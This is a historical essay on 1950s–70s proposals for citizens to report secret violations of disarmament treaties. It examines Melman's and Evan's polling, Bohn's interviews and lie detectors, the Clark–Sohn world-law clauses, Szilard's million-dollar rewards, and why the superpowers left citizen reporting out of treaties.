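The calculation needs only a small p, and Evan tried to find out whether people were willing to report at all. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates interviewed people in person in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and India from 7 to 13 March 1958. The newspaper *Yomiuri* carried out the Japanese interviews from 13 to 29 March. The interviewers asked three questions:

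1. Would you favour a worldwide organization that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles?
2. If it existed, would you favour making it each person's duty to report any secret attempt to make them?
3. If you yourself knew that someone in your country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would you report it to the organization's office there?

The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

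| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

The four smaller samples are only rough guides, since even a random sample of 200 to 300 people can be off by five or six percentage points. Evan acknowledged that some were also lopsided. In Japan, 43 per cent of those interviewed were college graduates. The Indian interviews covered only Delhi and two states, and reached 189 men but 61 women. Since 69 per cent of the Indian men and 44 per cent of the women said they would report, giving men and women equal weight would lower the Indian figure from 63 per cent to about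 57.

Evan expected support to fall from one question to the next, because each involved a greater sacrifice. Support did fall in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but it rose in the United States, where more people said they would report to the organization than wanted it to exist. Their comments may explain the difference, since people who opposed inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while people who said they would report talked about obeying the law.

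To find out what the answers meant, Evan put the same questions to two New York City groups with very different outlooks. The Federation of American Scientists had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons for over ten years. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, stood for patriotism and military strength. Of 32 Federation members, 97 per cent favoured inspection, 78 per cent favoured a duty to report and 84 per cent said they would report. Among 76 Legion members, the figures were 53, 59 and 59 per cent. In the Federation, 78 per cent said yes to every question, compared with 34 per cent in the Legion. The figures for all six countries fell between these two.

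Evan took the gap as a sign that the questions partly measured whether people put mankind above the nation. But the Legion members were more willing to report than the British public, which is odd if reporting means siding with a foreign body against one's own country. Evan conceded that many people had probably relied on familiar ideas about peace or legal duty.

Portnoy found a simpler problem in the wording. The third question asked about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and nobody can tell how many respondents took this to include their own government or a person acting on its orders. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang or a foreign agent could say yes without a conflict of loyalty. The American comments about obeying the law fit that reading well. Yet Melman considered evasion by a government, or by part of one, the more serious danger, and the poll may not have covered it.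 Portnoy also cites a 1964 Norwegian survey in which an overwhelming majority of respondents favoured inspection by the people and said they would cooperate personally.

Melman was particularly interested in the answers of scientists and engineers, because they were the people most likely to recognize a violation. Across the six countries, 84 per cent of them said they would report one, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. But the surveys included only 51 scientists and engineers, and Evan combined the results from all the countries. If most of the 51 were American, nationality might explain much of the difference, since 80 per cent of all Americans surveyed said they would report a violation.

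In every country studied, the more people worried about nuclear war, the more willing they were to report. Evan thought this favoured the scheme. The link could also weaken the scheme over time, because a treaty that worked would make people worry less.

Saying yes to an interviewer is easy, and *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) describes a common concern among researchers that answers about imaginary cases do not predict who will really blow the whistle. *To defy or not to defy*, by Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, tested how 149 people acted when an experimenter made an unethical request. It found that 77 per cent complied, 14 per cent refused and about 9 per cent reported the misconduct. Melman did not expect everyone to keep their word, but thought that even half of those who said yes would be a massive source of support.

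He could have discounted the poll much more heavily. Half of the British sample said they would report, and the example with 10,000 informed workers needs only 0.03 per cent to do so. The poll could overstate willingness more than a thousandfold and silence would still be unlikely. The difference between what people say and what they would do is therefore a smaller threat to Melman's scheme than it first appears. The poll's more serious limitation is that Evan questioned a cross-section of the public, while a government planning to cheat would pick its workers for their loyalty and show most of them only a fragment of the job.

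### Melman's doubts about the Soviet Union

Evan had no interviews from the Soviet Union or its allies, and Melman doubted that such interviews would have been of much use, because a poll can predict political behaviour only where people are free to hold their own opinions on public matters and criticize the government without fear of serious reprisal. As far as he could tell, these conditions hardly existed in the Soviet Union. If that continued, he wrote, inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors themselves.

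This is a large concession because Melman had proposed citizen reporting to fill the gaps in physical inspection. Those gaps would have been at least as wide in the Soviet Union, where inspectors would have had no detailed industrial statistics to start from. He assumed that the same rules would apply to every country, but in practice they would have exposed American cheating far more reliably than Soviet cheating, and an American government was unlikely to overlook the difference.

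Pool was more hopeful. He argued in Daedalus that constant propaganda and control had alienated many Soviet citizens from their rulers without making them less patriotic. Some slipped unsigned notes to foreign visitors, and people spoke of the government as "they". He thought such people might be at least as ready to help foreign inspectors as citizens of a free country would be. But Pool made an exception for times of vigorous terror, the case that worried Melman most. The notes also show only that their writers had a grievance and a moment alone with a foreigner, and a government could prevent workers at a secret missile plant from meeting foreigners alone.

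Melman still had some hope that the Soviet public could help with inspection. He thought that the mere presence of international inspectors might open up some possibilities, and that if they kept inviting people to cooperate, they might help create conditions in which people could do so. The Soviet government would first have had to let the inspectors in and allow them to broadcast.

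## Plans to question, oblige, reward and protect informants, 1956 to 1961

Melman's scheme depended on people volunteering to write to an inspectorate. Other planners in the same years considered people who would not volunteer, such as those who were afraid to write or would first want to know what would happen to their children. Lewis Bohn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, wanted inspectors to seek them out and question them. Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, put a duty to report into their plan for a world authority with its own courts. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, offered informants a million dollars each in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a satirical story about the end of the arms race.

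### Bohn's search for knowledge

Bohn first suggested his approach in a RAND memorandum of January 1956, two years before Melman's book appeared. He wanted inspectors to look for knowledge of a violation rather than for missiles and factories. That knowledge exists "in the minds of human beings", in a phrase that Bansak (2012) quotes, and a crew that moves a missile overnight will still remember where they took it. The approach became known as non-physical inspection, and Bohn also called it knowledge detection. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a RAND paper, said the method sought violations "in people, not in places", and recommended it as a supplement to physical inspection.

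*Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982), a catalogue from Canada's defence department, summarizes the version that Bohn published in 1961. His possible informants included scientists, politicians, guards, clerks, accountants, police officers, airmen and explorers. Some would come forward on their own initiative, and Bohn wanted their own governments to encourage them. Rotblat quotes the clause Bohn proposed for this. It would require every government in the treaty to make it a crime under its own law to break the treaty or to keep a violation secret from the international control agency. Each government would also have to publicize these laws, and failing to do so would itself be a major violation.

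Inspectors can check compliance with the rule about publicity more easily than they can find a secret missile workshop, because anyone with a radio can hear whether a country's leaders are urging people to report such workshops. A government that meant to cheat would have to spend years telling its own engineers that helping it was a crime. Portnoy thought such a campaign would damage morale inside a cheating government and leave officials unsure what the real policy was. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, whose 1963 proposal Crawford and colleagues also summarize, wanted leaders to repeat the message on the most solemn days of the year, such as 4 July in the United States and 1 May in the Soviet Union.

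Bohn proposed telephone offices throughout each country, where people could report violations anonymously even if the police were tapping the lines. He also wanted the control agency to stage occasional dummy violations to see whether anybody reported them. If people reported eight out of ten staged violations in a year and nothing else, the lack of other reports would be fairly good evidence that there had been no real violations. But an agency that smuggled a mock rocket into a country would look like a spy ring, and if it asked the government for permission, the government would know which calls not to block.

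Bohn did not want to rely on volunteers alone, so he proposed that each country draw up a list of perhaps a thousand people for closer inspection. Inspectors would ask them directly whether they had taken part in a violation or knew of one. In 1963 he adapted this plan to a ban on nuclear tests, where instruments could usually detect an explosion but not always locate it. About a hundred top officials and scientists in each country with a known or potential nuclear capability would appear before an international committee at intervals. Bohn also wanted rival countries to exchange nuclear scientists and do research together, so that leading scientists would know each other well and any who wanted to report a violation could ask for asylum abroad.

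Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, proposed even wider powers that year. He suggested that inspectors might question any citizen, except perhaps heads of state, and that a country might punish people who refused to answer or lied. He also suggested a tax-free reward of $100,000 or more for a report that inspectors could verify.

Questioning puts informants at less risk than letters or telephone calls do. The police can punish someone for choosing to write to the inspectorate, but everyone on an interview list has to attend, and an official who reveals something in a private interview can later say that he told the inspectors nothing. This protection depends on who writes the list. Under Bohn's plan the government would write it, and a government that wanted to cheat could give the secret work to people it had left off. *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability*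 (Orlansky, 1964) describes a better arrangement, in which inspectors regularly question some proportion of the people who would know about weapons or troop movements from their jobs, probably choosing them at random.

### Lie detectors

Bohn expected that some people would lie to the inspectors, so he wanted instruments to record their bodily reactions while they answered. The usual instrument was the polygraph, which records changes in breathing, heart rate and the electrical resistance of the skin. Orlansky reviewed the evidence on its accuracy for the Pentagon and found very little. Defense Department agencies had given about 200,000 polygraph tests in ten years without keeping the figures needed to show how often the examiners were right. The polygraph shows only that a person is agitated, and the examiner has to work out whether the cause is lying or something else, such as anger at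 the question or embarrassment about another matter.

Orlansky still thought that knowledge detection might be an easier job for the polygraph than a criminal case. Arms inspectors need only a lead, while a criminal investigator has to be right about one particular person. If several people reacted to the same question, inspectors could search the place it concerned. Questions can also uncover plans for future weapons, which leave little for a satellite to photograph.

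A simple example shows how much this asks of the test. In 1941 the psychologist Dael Wolfle predicted that highly competent examiners would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that this holds for liars and honest people alike, and that inspectors ask all 1,000 people on a list whether they know of a violation. Everybody says no. The number who seem to be lying would on average be:

- if nobody knows of a violation: 1,000 × 0.2 = 200
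- if 10 people know of one: (10 × 0.8) + (990 × 0.2) = 206
- if 100 people know of one: (100 × 0.8) + (900 × 0.2) = 260

Chance alone would often move these totals by a dozen or so, and occasionally by 25. Inspectors could not notice 10 people with a secret, but they would probably notice 100.

Even then, they would have to know that honest people fail the test 20 per cent of the time. If honest Soviet officials failed it 26 per cent of the time, perhaps because a foreigner asking about bombs frightened them, 1,000 tests would normally produce 260 alarms in a country with nothing to hide. For this purpose, a mediocre test with a known error rate would therefore be more useful than a better test with an unknown one. Nobody had properly measured how often honest people failed, even among Americans, and Orlansky saw formidable questions about whether the method would work across cultures.

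A government could also prepare its people for lie detector tests. Orlansky found evidence that training, possibly with drugs and hypnosis, could distort the readings, and he rated Soviet expertise in lie detection as at least equal to American expertise. Leaders who misled foreigners for what they saw as their country's good might show no sign of deception. Even more simply, a government could keep its leaders ignorant of the secret work so that they could deny it truthfully.

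Some of Bohn's contemporaries wanted to go further. The physiologist Ralph Gerard suggested that technicians from a rival power or the United Nations test statesmen for truthfulness while they spoke officially for their countries, in negotiations or in public. E. B. McNeil reviewed the techniques that might serve "psychological inspection", including truth serums, LSD, brainwashing and electrodes in the brain. McNeil admitted that several might be too intrusive, and suggested as a practical minimum that inspectors learn to observe people as clinical psychologists do. Even the polygraph would have been hard to impose on Americans, since their own police could not force a suspect to take the test. Orlansky also doubted that it would work on an unwilling person.

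Bohn knew that the polygraph's accuracy had not been established and wanted a research programme to measure it. He would have used it in his test-ban plan only if someone had made it reliable. Leaving it out weakens the plan less than one might expect, because a frightened official who wants to talk needs a private room and a good reason to be there far more than a polygraph.

### The Clark–Sohn clauses

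Clark and Sohn's book *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) is a detailed draft of a new United Nations Charter, under which every nation would give up its armed forces and keep only police. The UN would have its own military force, inspection service and courts.

Clark and Sohn used "world law" to mean rules that bind individuals directly. If a general breaks an ordinary treaty, other countries can only complain to the general's government, which may have given the order. Under their plan, the UN could put the general on trial. The same authority would let it impose a duty on a clerk or an engineer without waiting for a national parliament to act.

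The clauses on reporting are in the part of the plan on disarmament, and Rotblat quotes them from the 1960 second edition. "Any person having any information concerning any violation" must report it immediately to the UN Inspection Service, which supervises how nations and individuals meet their obligations. The General Assembly is to make regulations for rewards, and for asylum for informants and their families. No nation may penalize anyone, "directly, or indirectly", for giving the UN information about a violation.

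The duty to report sets no threshold of certainty, so even a rumour heard in a canteen would seem to count, and the inspectors would have to sort through all the reports. The ban on penalties protects organizations as well as individuals, so a trade union or a scientific society could safely send in its own report. But the ban applies only to nations. Dismissing an informant from a state-owned factory would presumably break it, while a private American company could dismiss one unless the UN or Congress passed a further law. Portnoy pointed out that no law could protect informants from neighbours who shunned them.

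The rest of the plan provides the means to enforce the ban on penalties. A UN court could try police officers who arrested an informant, and their government would have no army to resist the UN's. But a government that had secretly kept some nuclear bombs would be the best able to defy the UN, and its citizens would most need protection.

Clark and Sohn later made the plan easier to adopt. Amending the UN Charter requires the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The third edition (1966) kept the revised Charter but added an alternative, a separate organization for disarmament and development that states could set up by treaty.

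### Szilard's million dollars

The narrator of Szilard's story, a historian looking back from a disarmed future, describes an institute in Vienna where Soviet and American biologists claim to have taught dolphins science and received political advice in return. Szilard hints that the dolphins never advised anybody and that the scientists used the dolphins' prestige to promote their own advice. In 1987 the institute invites scientific advisers from the United States, the Soviet Union and China to discuss how disarmed countries could convince one another that they were not cheating.

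The institute begins by setting aside the usual argument over which inspection rights each side should demand. Each great power may leave the agreement at any time without giving a reason, so any power that wants the agreement to last must find its own way to reassure the others. The Russians say that once they have no military secrets left, they will admit as many foreign inspectors as anyone wants. Most of the Americans reply that even an unlimited number of inspectors might not find hidden bombs if Soviet scientists and engineers wholeheartedly helped hide them.

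One of the Russians then proposes to recruit those scientists and engineers. The Soviet premier would tell the country, over and over again, that the government wanted to keep the agreement and that any secret violation must be the work of overzealous subordinates. Reporting one would be a patriotic duty. It would also earn $1 million from the Soviet government, a sum worth more than $10 million today. Szilard works out the procedure in some detail:

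1. The informant walks into an office of the International Control Commission, with the whole family if need be, and makes a statement. Every Russian city has an office, and the larger ones have several.
2. If the Commission decides that the statement reveals a violation, the Soviet government immediately deposits $1 million with it.
3. The government gets the money back if the information turns out to be false, but it has to prove this.
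4. The informant may take the family abroad or stay in Russia. Anyone who stays reports to the Commission every six months, to show that nobody has arrested or shot them, and collects part of the money each time.
5. Arresting or shooting an informant is another violation, and reporting it earns another $1 million.

The Americans are enthusiastic and want the same system at home. They point out that income tax would make the award almost meaningless, so the Treasury would have to exempt it.

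Blaming overzealous subordinates lets the informant feel loyal and lets the government pay without admitting that it ordered anything. The reward is harder to defend. Rotblat thought paying informants more than their expenses might encourage false reports, and in this scheme the accused government would have to prove that a bomb somebody described did not exist. Two dishonest officials could also hide a bomb, "discover" it and split the million.

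Szilard's Russians also warn that the system would suit only a world with hardly any weapons left. As long as they kept some rockets on trucks and trains for their defence, they could not allow informants to report where those rockets were. The institute suggests that international inspectors travel with each permitted rocket, so that citizens can recognize an illegal one by the absence of inspectors. It also suggests letting governments "inspect" informants while they give their information, to make sure they don't reveal the position of a legal rocket. Few people would say anything with an official from the accused government listening.

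### Szilard's hidden-bomb game

Szilard meant the scheme seriously. In *On Disarmament* (1961), he made much the same offer on behalf of the United States, with the million dollars coming from the President's contingency fund. He submitted the paper to a Pugwash conference, one of a series that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He had discussed citizen reporting with Khrushchev on 5 October 1960 and with others in Moscow that December, and came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider creating the conditions for it.

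He was less sure that the Soviet government could create them. Soviet citizens might find it hard to believe that any agency would act against the government's orders, so an appeal to expose disobedient subordinates might puzzle them. He thought the system ought to work well in America, but that people who kept looking for bombs and never found any would soon lose interest.

So he proposed a game in which the government would appoint committees of three to seven people, and each committee would hide a bomb or a rocket. The members could lie, cheat and threaten to keep the place secret, and for every year they succeeded they would earn a bonus equal to their regular salary. The government would give the Control Commission a sealed, numbered envelope describing each hiding place, along with other envelopes that contained only a blank sheet. Whenever a citizen found a bomb and claimed the reward,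 the government would have to name the matching envelope, and if there was none, the bomb would be a violation.

Other countries could open some of the remaining envelopes, perhaps fifty at random, to see how many bombs the public had missed. Suppose that citizens have found 160 bombs, that 400 envelopes are left, and that 5 of the 50 opened describe a hiding place:

- 5 ÷ 50 = 10 per cent of the envelopes describe a bomb
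- 10 per cent of 400 = 40 bombs still hidden
- 160 ÷ (160 + 40) = 80 per cent of the bombs found

Fifty is a small sample, so the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 65 to 92 per cent. Repeating the exercise would show how long a bomb usually stayed hidden. Szilard thought that if this was rarely more than a year or two, other nations need not fear a secret stockpile.

Szilard argued that a bomb hidden outside the game would be just as likely to be discovered as one inside it. He was partly right, because somebody who finds a bomb in a barn can't tell which kind it is and can report it as part of a patriotic game instead of accusing anyone of treachery. But the government would know, and it could leave the game bombs to civil servants who wanted a bonus and give the illegal ones to its best counter-intelligence officers. The game would also scatter real bombs around the country,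 in the care of small committees with permission to lie about them.

He also suggested that foreign governments hire American citizens as plainclothes inspectors, with badges that would make them immune from arrest. The American government would not know who most of them were. To make sure they weren't working as subversives, the Control Commission would reveal a few randomly chosen names each year, and the FBI would watch those people.

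### The three designs compared

| | Bohn | Clark and Sohn | Szilard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | National law requires people to disclose violations; inspectors also question those on a list | World law requires any person to report at once | The head of government calls reporting a patriotic duty |
| Channel | Telephone offices for anonymous calls; regular interviews | UN Inspection Service | Walk-in offices in every city |
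| Reward | Financial and other rewards, with no fixed amount | For the General Assembly to decide | $1 million tax-free from the accused government |
| Protection | Anonymity; in the 1963 version, asylum for scientists | Asylum for the family; nations may not penalize informants | Freedom to leave with the family; regular checks on those who stay |
| Penalty for silence | Criminal punishment under national law | None in the reporting clauses | None |

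Bohn was the only one of these planners to specify a punishment for failing to report, though Melman's own scheme included one by 1962. Portnoy doubted that punishment would make people speak. It might even keep some people quiet, because anyone who hesitated for a year before reporting would have to confess to a year of crime. A law of this kind would therefore need to forgive late reports.

### An engineer in a closed city

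The Soviet Union built its nuclear weapons in closed cities, which did not appear on public maps and which people could enter or leave only with a pass. Suppose a treaty has abolished nuclear weapons, and an engineer lives in one of these cities with his wife and two children. His plant now officially makes parts for power reactors, but in a locked workshop he has seen new plutonium castings, which he knows only a bomb needs. He is unusually well informed, because even high Soviet officials knew only part of the total picture, according to an American negotiator whom Portnoy quotes.

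Under Bohn's plan, the engineer can telephone the control agency without giving his name, provided that the treaty has put an office inside the fence. But if the police hear the caller describe the castings, they can narrow the search to the few people who have been in that workshop. An interview would be safer because he would have an innocent reason to attend, but his government wrote the list of people to be interviewed and left him off it. He also has little fear of the national law that makes silence a crime, because the prosecutor works for the same government.

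The Clark–Sohn plan gives him a duty that his government can't cancel. If he reaches a UN inspector, he can ask for asylum for all four of them. But the security police may reach him first. The UN would then have to learn from somebody else that he had disappeared, and he might be dead by the time its courts tried the officers. The threat of a trial could still deter officers who expected the UN to stay in charge, but it would do less to deter those who expected their country to become the only one with nuclear weapons.

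Szilard's plan would protect the engineer best once he was inside the Commission's office. The money would be on deposit, his family could leave, and if they stayed, any neighbour who reported his arrest could claim a million dollars. But a couple walking towards that office with two children and luggage would be easy to spot, and a guard could turn them back at the door. If the plant's director ordered the castings without Moscow's knowledge, Moscow would have good reason to pay the engineer and thank him. But if Moscow ordered them, it would have to keep its promise to pay him and let him leave after he had exposed it. Portnoy found it difficult to imagine how anyone could deliver the reward, or protect the right to leave, against a hostile government.

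So each plan helps the engineer more after he has made contact than in making it. Combining parts of the plans would help. Inspectors could choose names at random from everyone living in the closed city, interview each person in private with the family nearby, and offer Szilard's terms to anyone with something to say. The government would see hundreds of families go in and come out without knowing which had talked. It would know if a family didn't return home, but by then the inspectors would have the information.

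### What an ordinary treaty could carry

None of that would require a world government. States can promise one another to change their own criminal law, as parties to the 1948 Genocide Convention did when they agreed to punish genocide. A disarmament treaty could likewise include Bohn's law against concealment, his publicity rule, his interviews and his telephone offices. It could give the inspectorate's staff diplomatic immunity and let them open offices in closed cities. It could improve on Szilard's deposit by making every government pay into a fund abroad when it signed, so that no government would have to find a million dollars for an informant who had already accused it.

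The plan needs a world authority, or something close to one, where it has to work against the government's will. Only a body with power over individuals could oblige the engineer to report in a country that had refused to pass the law, or try the officers who arrested him. Getting his family past the guards without the government's consent would take force. Some of this authority can exist on a smaller scale. Rotblat pointed to the European Community, whose laws took precedence over those of its member countries, though its members had joined willingly and its courts had no army to enforce their rulings.

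A treaty can forbid a government to punish informants, as the Clark–Sohn clauses do, but without UN courts and troops it needs another way to enforce the ban. Szilard relied on the right to withdraw. If the Soviet Union arrested an informant or closed an office, the United States could withdraw and rearm without first proving anything about hidden bombs. This would deter a government that valued the treaty more than its secret weapons, but it would do little to deter one that needed the treaty to last only until the weapons were ready.

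The threat also has to be believable, and in the story some of the Americans doubt that their country would leave the agreement even after a rather serious violation. The institute responds by dividing disarmament into ten levels. A great power that catches another cheating can go back up one or more levels and still keep the rest of the agreement.

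## Why governments left citizen reporting out of treaties, 1959 to 1979

In September 1960 Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. At a question-and-answer session, a scientist asked him whether he would agree to a system that taught whole populations to detect violations of disarmament and report them to an international agency. Khrushchev accepted the idea on behalf of the Soviet government and said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time", according to The New York Times of 27 September, which Portnoy quotes.

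No government appears to have given Khrushchev a text on citizen reporting to sign. Leo Szilard may have come closest, in a two-hour meeting with him on 5 October 1960. Szilard's *Conversation with K on October 5* (1960), written from his notes four days later, reports that Khrushchev read a memorandum Szilard had brought, wholeheartedly accepted one underlined passage and offered to sign a statement of it on the spot. Szilard put this off because he had other points to raise. His record does not reproduce the passage, but it may have concerned citizen reporting, since he later wrote that they had discussed the subject that day.

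Szilard described the meeting to William Foster, a businessman who was advising Richard Nixon's presidential campaign. Letters from Olin Mathieson (1960), the chemical company where Foster was a vice-president, show that Foster briefed Nixon's chief of staff, with "no commitments" asked or given. A year later Foster became the first head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so at least one senior American official knew what Khrushchev had told Szilard. Khrushchev had also said he would accept a direct telephone line to the American president. The two governments set up a teleprinter hot line in 1963, but they never followed up his promise about citizen reporting in the same way.

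### What the superpowers proposed

Citizen reporting would have been most useful under general and complete disarmament, which meant abolishing all national armed forces beyond those needed for internal order. Khrushchev proposed this to the General Assembly in 1959 and, according to Time's *The United Nations The Old Songs*, wanted every state to finish within four years. In September 1961, the American negotiator John McCloy and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on eight principles for a treaty. The United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961) provides for an International Disarmament Organization, whose inspectors would have unrestricted access to "all places as necessary". It has no provision for inspectors to question people or for citizens to approach them. This omission proves little, because the American Secretary of State, Dean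 Rusk, described the text as a statement of principles and not a plan, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

Detailed drafts followed. A report to the United Nations lists a Soviet draft treaty of 15 March 1962 and two American plans, all sent to a committee of 18 nations in Geneva. The later American plan, the United Nations' *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament* (1962), begins with a three-year stage in which the main military powers would cut their major armaments by 30 per cent. Each government would declare what it owned. Inspectors would check the cuts and make sure that nobody was doing forbidden work at undeclared locations. The outline leaves the methods for this to an annex that the parties still had to negotiate.

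Bohn's telephone offices or Melman's letters would have fit naturally in such an annex, since they were meant to find undeclared locations. The best evidence that no government proposed them is a 1968 book by David Wainhouse, which set out to examine every verification procedure discussed in disarmament negotiations since the Second World War. Portnoy found no hint in the book of inspection by the people. A diplomat could still have raised the idea privately.

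A Soviet plan of 1946 came closer to citizen reporting than any of these drafts. *Arms Inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) describes it as a proposed ban on atomic weapons under which each government would pass a law punishing violations. Bohn later wanted such laws too, but he added a duty to report violations to an international agency. Without that duty, a cheating government's own police and courts would have had to prosecute people for following its orders.

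### Soviet secrecy and American caution

The Soviet government openly objected to inspection as espionage. Khrushchev told Western leaders in 1960 that control without disarmament was nothing but intelligence work. When McCloy and Zorin published their principles, they also exchanged letters about a sentence the Soviet side had refused to accept, which would have let inspectors check the weapons each country kept as well as the ones it destroyed. Zorin replied that this would be legalized espionage.

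Finkelstein gives two reasons for the Soviet position. Soviet military strength depended on secrecy far more than Western strength did, and the Communist system of government also depended on it. The second reason was the bigger obstacle to citizen reporting. A government can restrict a foreign inspector to an escorted, fixed route, but if it lets an engineer write to foreigners about a secret factory, it gives up the power to decide what its own citizens may discuss.

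Khrushchev's promise was probably conditional, though it seems to contradict all this. *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960), from the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reports that he interrupted a speech by the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to shout that he would accept any form of controls if the West accepted his disarmament proposals. The Soviets officially argued that states would have nothing left to hide once they had disarmed. The promise had some value, because a scheme for finding hidden bombs would be most useful at that point, but it didn't help the West check the reductions that had to come first.

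Soviet diplomats were much less willing to accept inspections that might begin soon. The same newsletter reports that they denounced the United States at an International Atomic Energy Agency conference in Vienna that September for wanting to pry into other countries' reactors. In the nuclear test-ban talks, they had offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Americans wanted 20. A government that offered so few inspections was unlikely to invite letters from more than 200 million people.

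Soviet secrecy doesn't explain why the United States did not propose citizen reporting. Khrushchev had made his promise in public, so the Americans could have offered him a treaty text and left him to sign it or back down. Eisenhower had put the Soviet Union in a similar position with his Open Skies proposal at Geneva in 1955, and was widely praised for it. Portnoy thought proposing the scheme was perhaps the only accurate way to learn how governments would respond. American officials may never have taken the promise seriously enough to test it, or they may not have wanted such a system at home.

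Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the test-ban talks, describes an American government that wanted strong international institutions but was very reluctant to give up any of its own sovereignty. Finkelstein doubted that even the United States could easily accept inspection that might expose industrial and commercial secrets.

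Finkelstein also warned that arguments about inspection could hide other disagreements. It was easier for both sides to argue about inspectors than to reveal which weapons they most wanted to keep. The charge of espionage may therefore not have been the Soviet negotiators' real or only reason for objecting to inspection.

### Laws against disclosure

An American who reported a secret missile plant to an international inspectorate would have risked prosecution under the espionage laws, which make it a crime to pass defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it. Soviet law defined treason to include both giving a state secret to a foreign state and fleeing abroad. A Soviet engineer who reported a violation and took up Szilard's offer of a new life in another country could have committed treason both by reporting and by leaving.

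*International Inspection* (1959), an article in the journal *International Organization*, cites Louis Henkin's conclusion in a 1958 book that inspection faced no major constitutional barriers in the United States. But Henkin found "an air of unreality, redolent of Utopia" in talk of letting foreigners into American military installations and perhaps ending prosecutions for espionage. The article adds that Melman's rewards for informants conflicted with how nations define loyalty and treason.

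Changing the Soviet criminal code would not have made informants safe either. Portnoy draws on a study of Soviet law by Zigurds Zile, who pointed out that the Communist Party's disciplinary procedures stood above state law. The party was involved in so much of everyday life that it could punish people without taking them to court. Portnoy refers readers to another study, by Harold Berman and Peter Maggs, for the difficulty of guaranteeing anyone's right to emigrate.

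These laws explain why an individual might stay silent better than they explain why governments left citizen reporting out of treaties, because governments write their own secrecy laws and can agree to change them. But the politicians who would have had to vote for the change were unwilling to do so. According to FAS, a US Senate subcommittee threatened throughout the autumn of 1960 to prosecute the chemist Linus Pauling for contempt. Pauling had sent the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests, signed by 11,021 scientists from 49 countries, and he refused to name the people who had helped collect the signatures because he expected reprisals against them. Those people had disclosed no secrets. Any treaty that encouraged Americans to report secret weapons work to an international body would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the same Senate.

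### False reports and Portnoy's screening plan

A reporting scheme could also fail if too many people used it. False reports could bury the true ones, and Portnoy feared that a stream of ambiguous reports would also set off one international crisis after another, until one side gave up on the treaty. Bohn and Galtung had both noticed the problem, but according to Portnoy no supporter of the idea had tried to solve it.

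He proposed three steps:

1. The authority passes each report to a rival of the accused country. The rival compares it with what it knows from satellites, spies and other sources, and drops most of the reports.
2. If a report still looks serious, the accused government sees it and has to explain. It can supply documents and, where necessary, allow an inspection on the spot.
3. If the government can't show that it has kept the treaty, or won't correct a violation, the other parties apply sanctions.

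Portnoy took this sequence from the European Commission of Human Rights, whose record had reassured him. The Commission rejected 95 per cent of its 4,600 applications without asking the accused government for comments, and about 150 more after hearing from the government. It then combined 39 of the remaining 53 because they raised the same issue. As a result, few cases reached higher bodies.

These figures show that an office can process the reports it receives while seldom involving governments. They are much weaker evidence that it can tell true reports from false ones. The Commission could reject a true complaint because it was anonymous or too late, or because the applicant had not yet tried the domestic courts. An arms inspectorate could not safely discard a letter about a hidden warhead just because it was unsigned.

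The Commission's workload was also small, at about 270 applications a year. The United States and the Soviet Union together had roughly 450 million people in 1970. If one person in 10,000 wrote each year, and the authority dismissed 95 per cent of the letters at the first step, the numbers would be:

- 450,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 45,000 letters a year
- 5 per cent of 45,000 = 2,250 letters a year that need an answer from the accused government, or about six a day

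The one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, and the number of letters would probably fall as the novelty wore off. But even an excellent filter could leave enough accusations for two suspicious governments to dispute all year.

Portnoy's first step has a worse problem, which is that a Soviet machinist who wrote about a strange metal ring would be sending her letter, through a sorting office, to the United States government. That is very close to what Moscow meant by espionage. The procedure makes false reports easier to catch, but it also makes honest reporting look more like treason. If the second step shows her letter to Soviet officials, they may recognize who wrote it.

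Portnoy expected some governments to object to a rival acting as judge. He replied that two countries that had freely chosen a treaty would both want to keep it, so neither would make unreasonable demands. But he admitted that international politics doesn't regularly follow such logic. One side might think an inspection essential while the other was convinced its only purpose was spying. He therefore wanted citizen reporting to begin as a supplement to other methods and take on more weight only if it worked.

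### Missiles that satellites could count

By the mid-1960s the superpowers had stopped negotiating seriously about complete disarmament and were looking for smaller agreements. Jacobson and Stein call the 1963 test ban the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's defences against such missiles to two sites with 100 launchers each.

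Both sides would verify these limits by national technical means, chiefly their own satellites. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other sensors, or to deliberately hide things in ways that impeded verification. Missile silos are large and take long enough to build that a satellite would pass overhead many times, so neither government needed informants to count the other's silos. Hiding a few extra missiles would hardly have mattered when each side was allowed well over a thousand.

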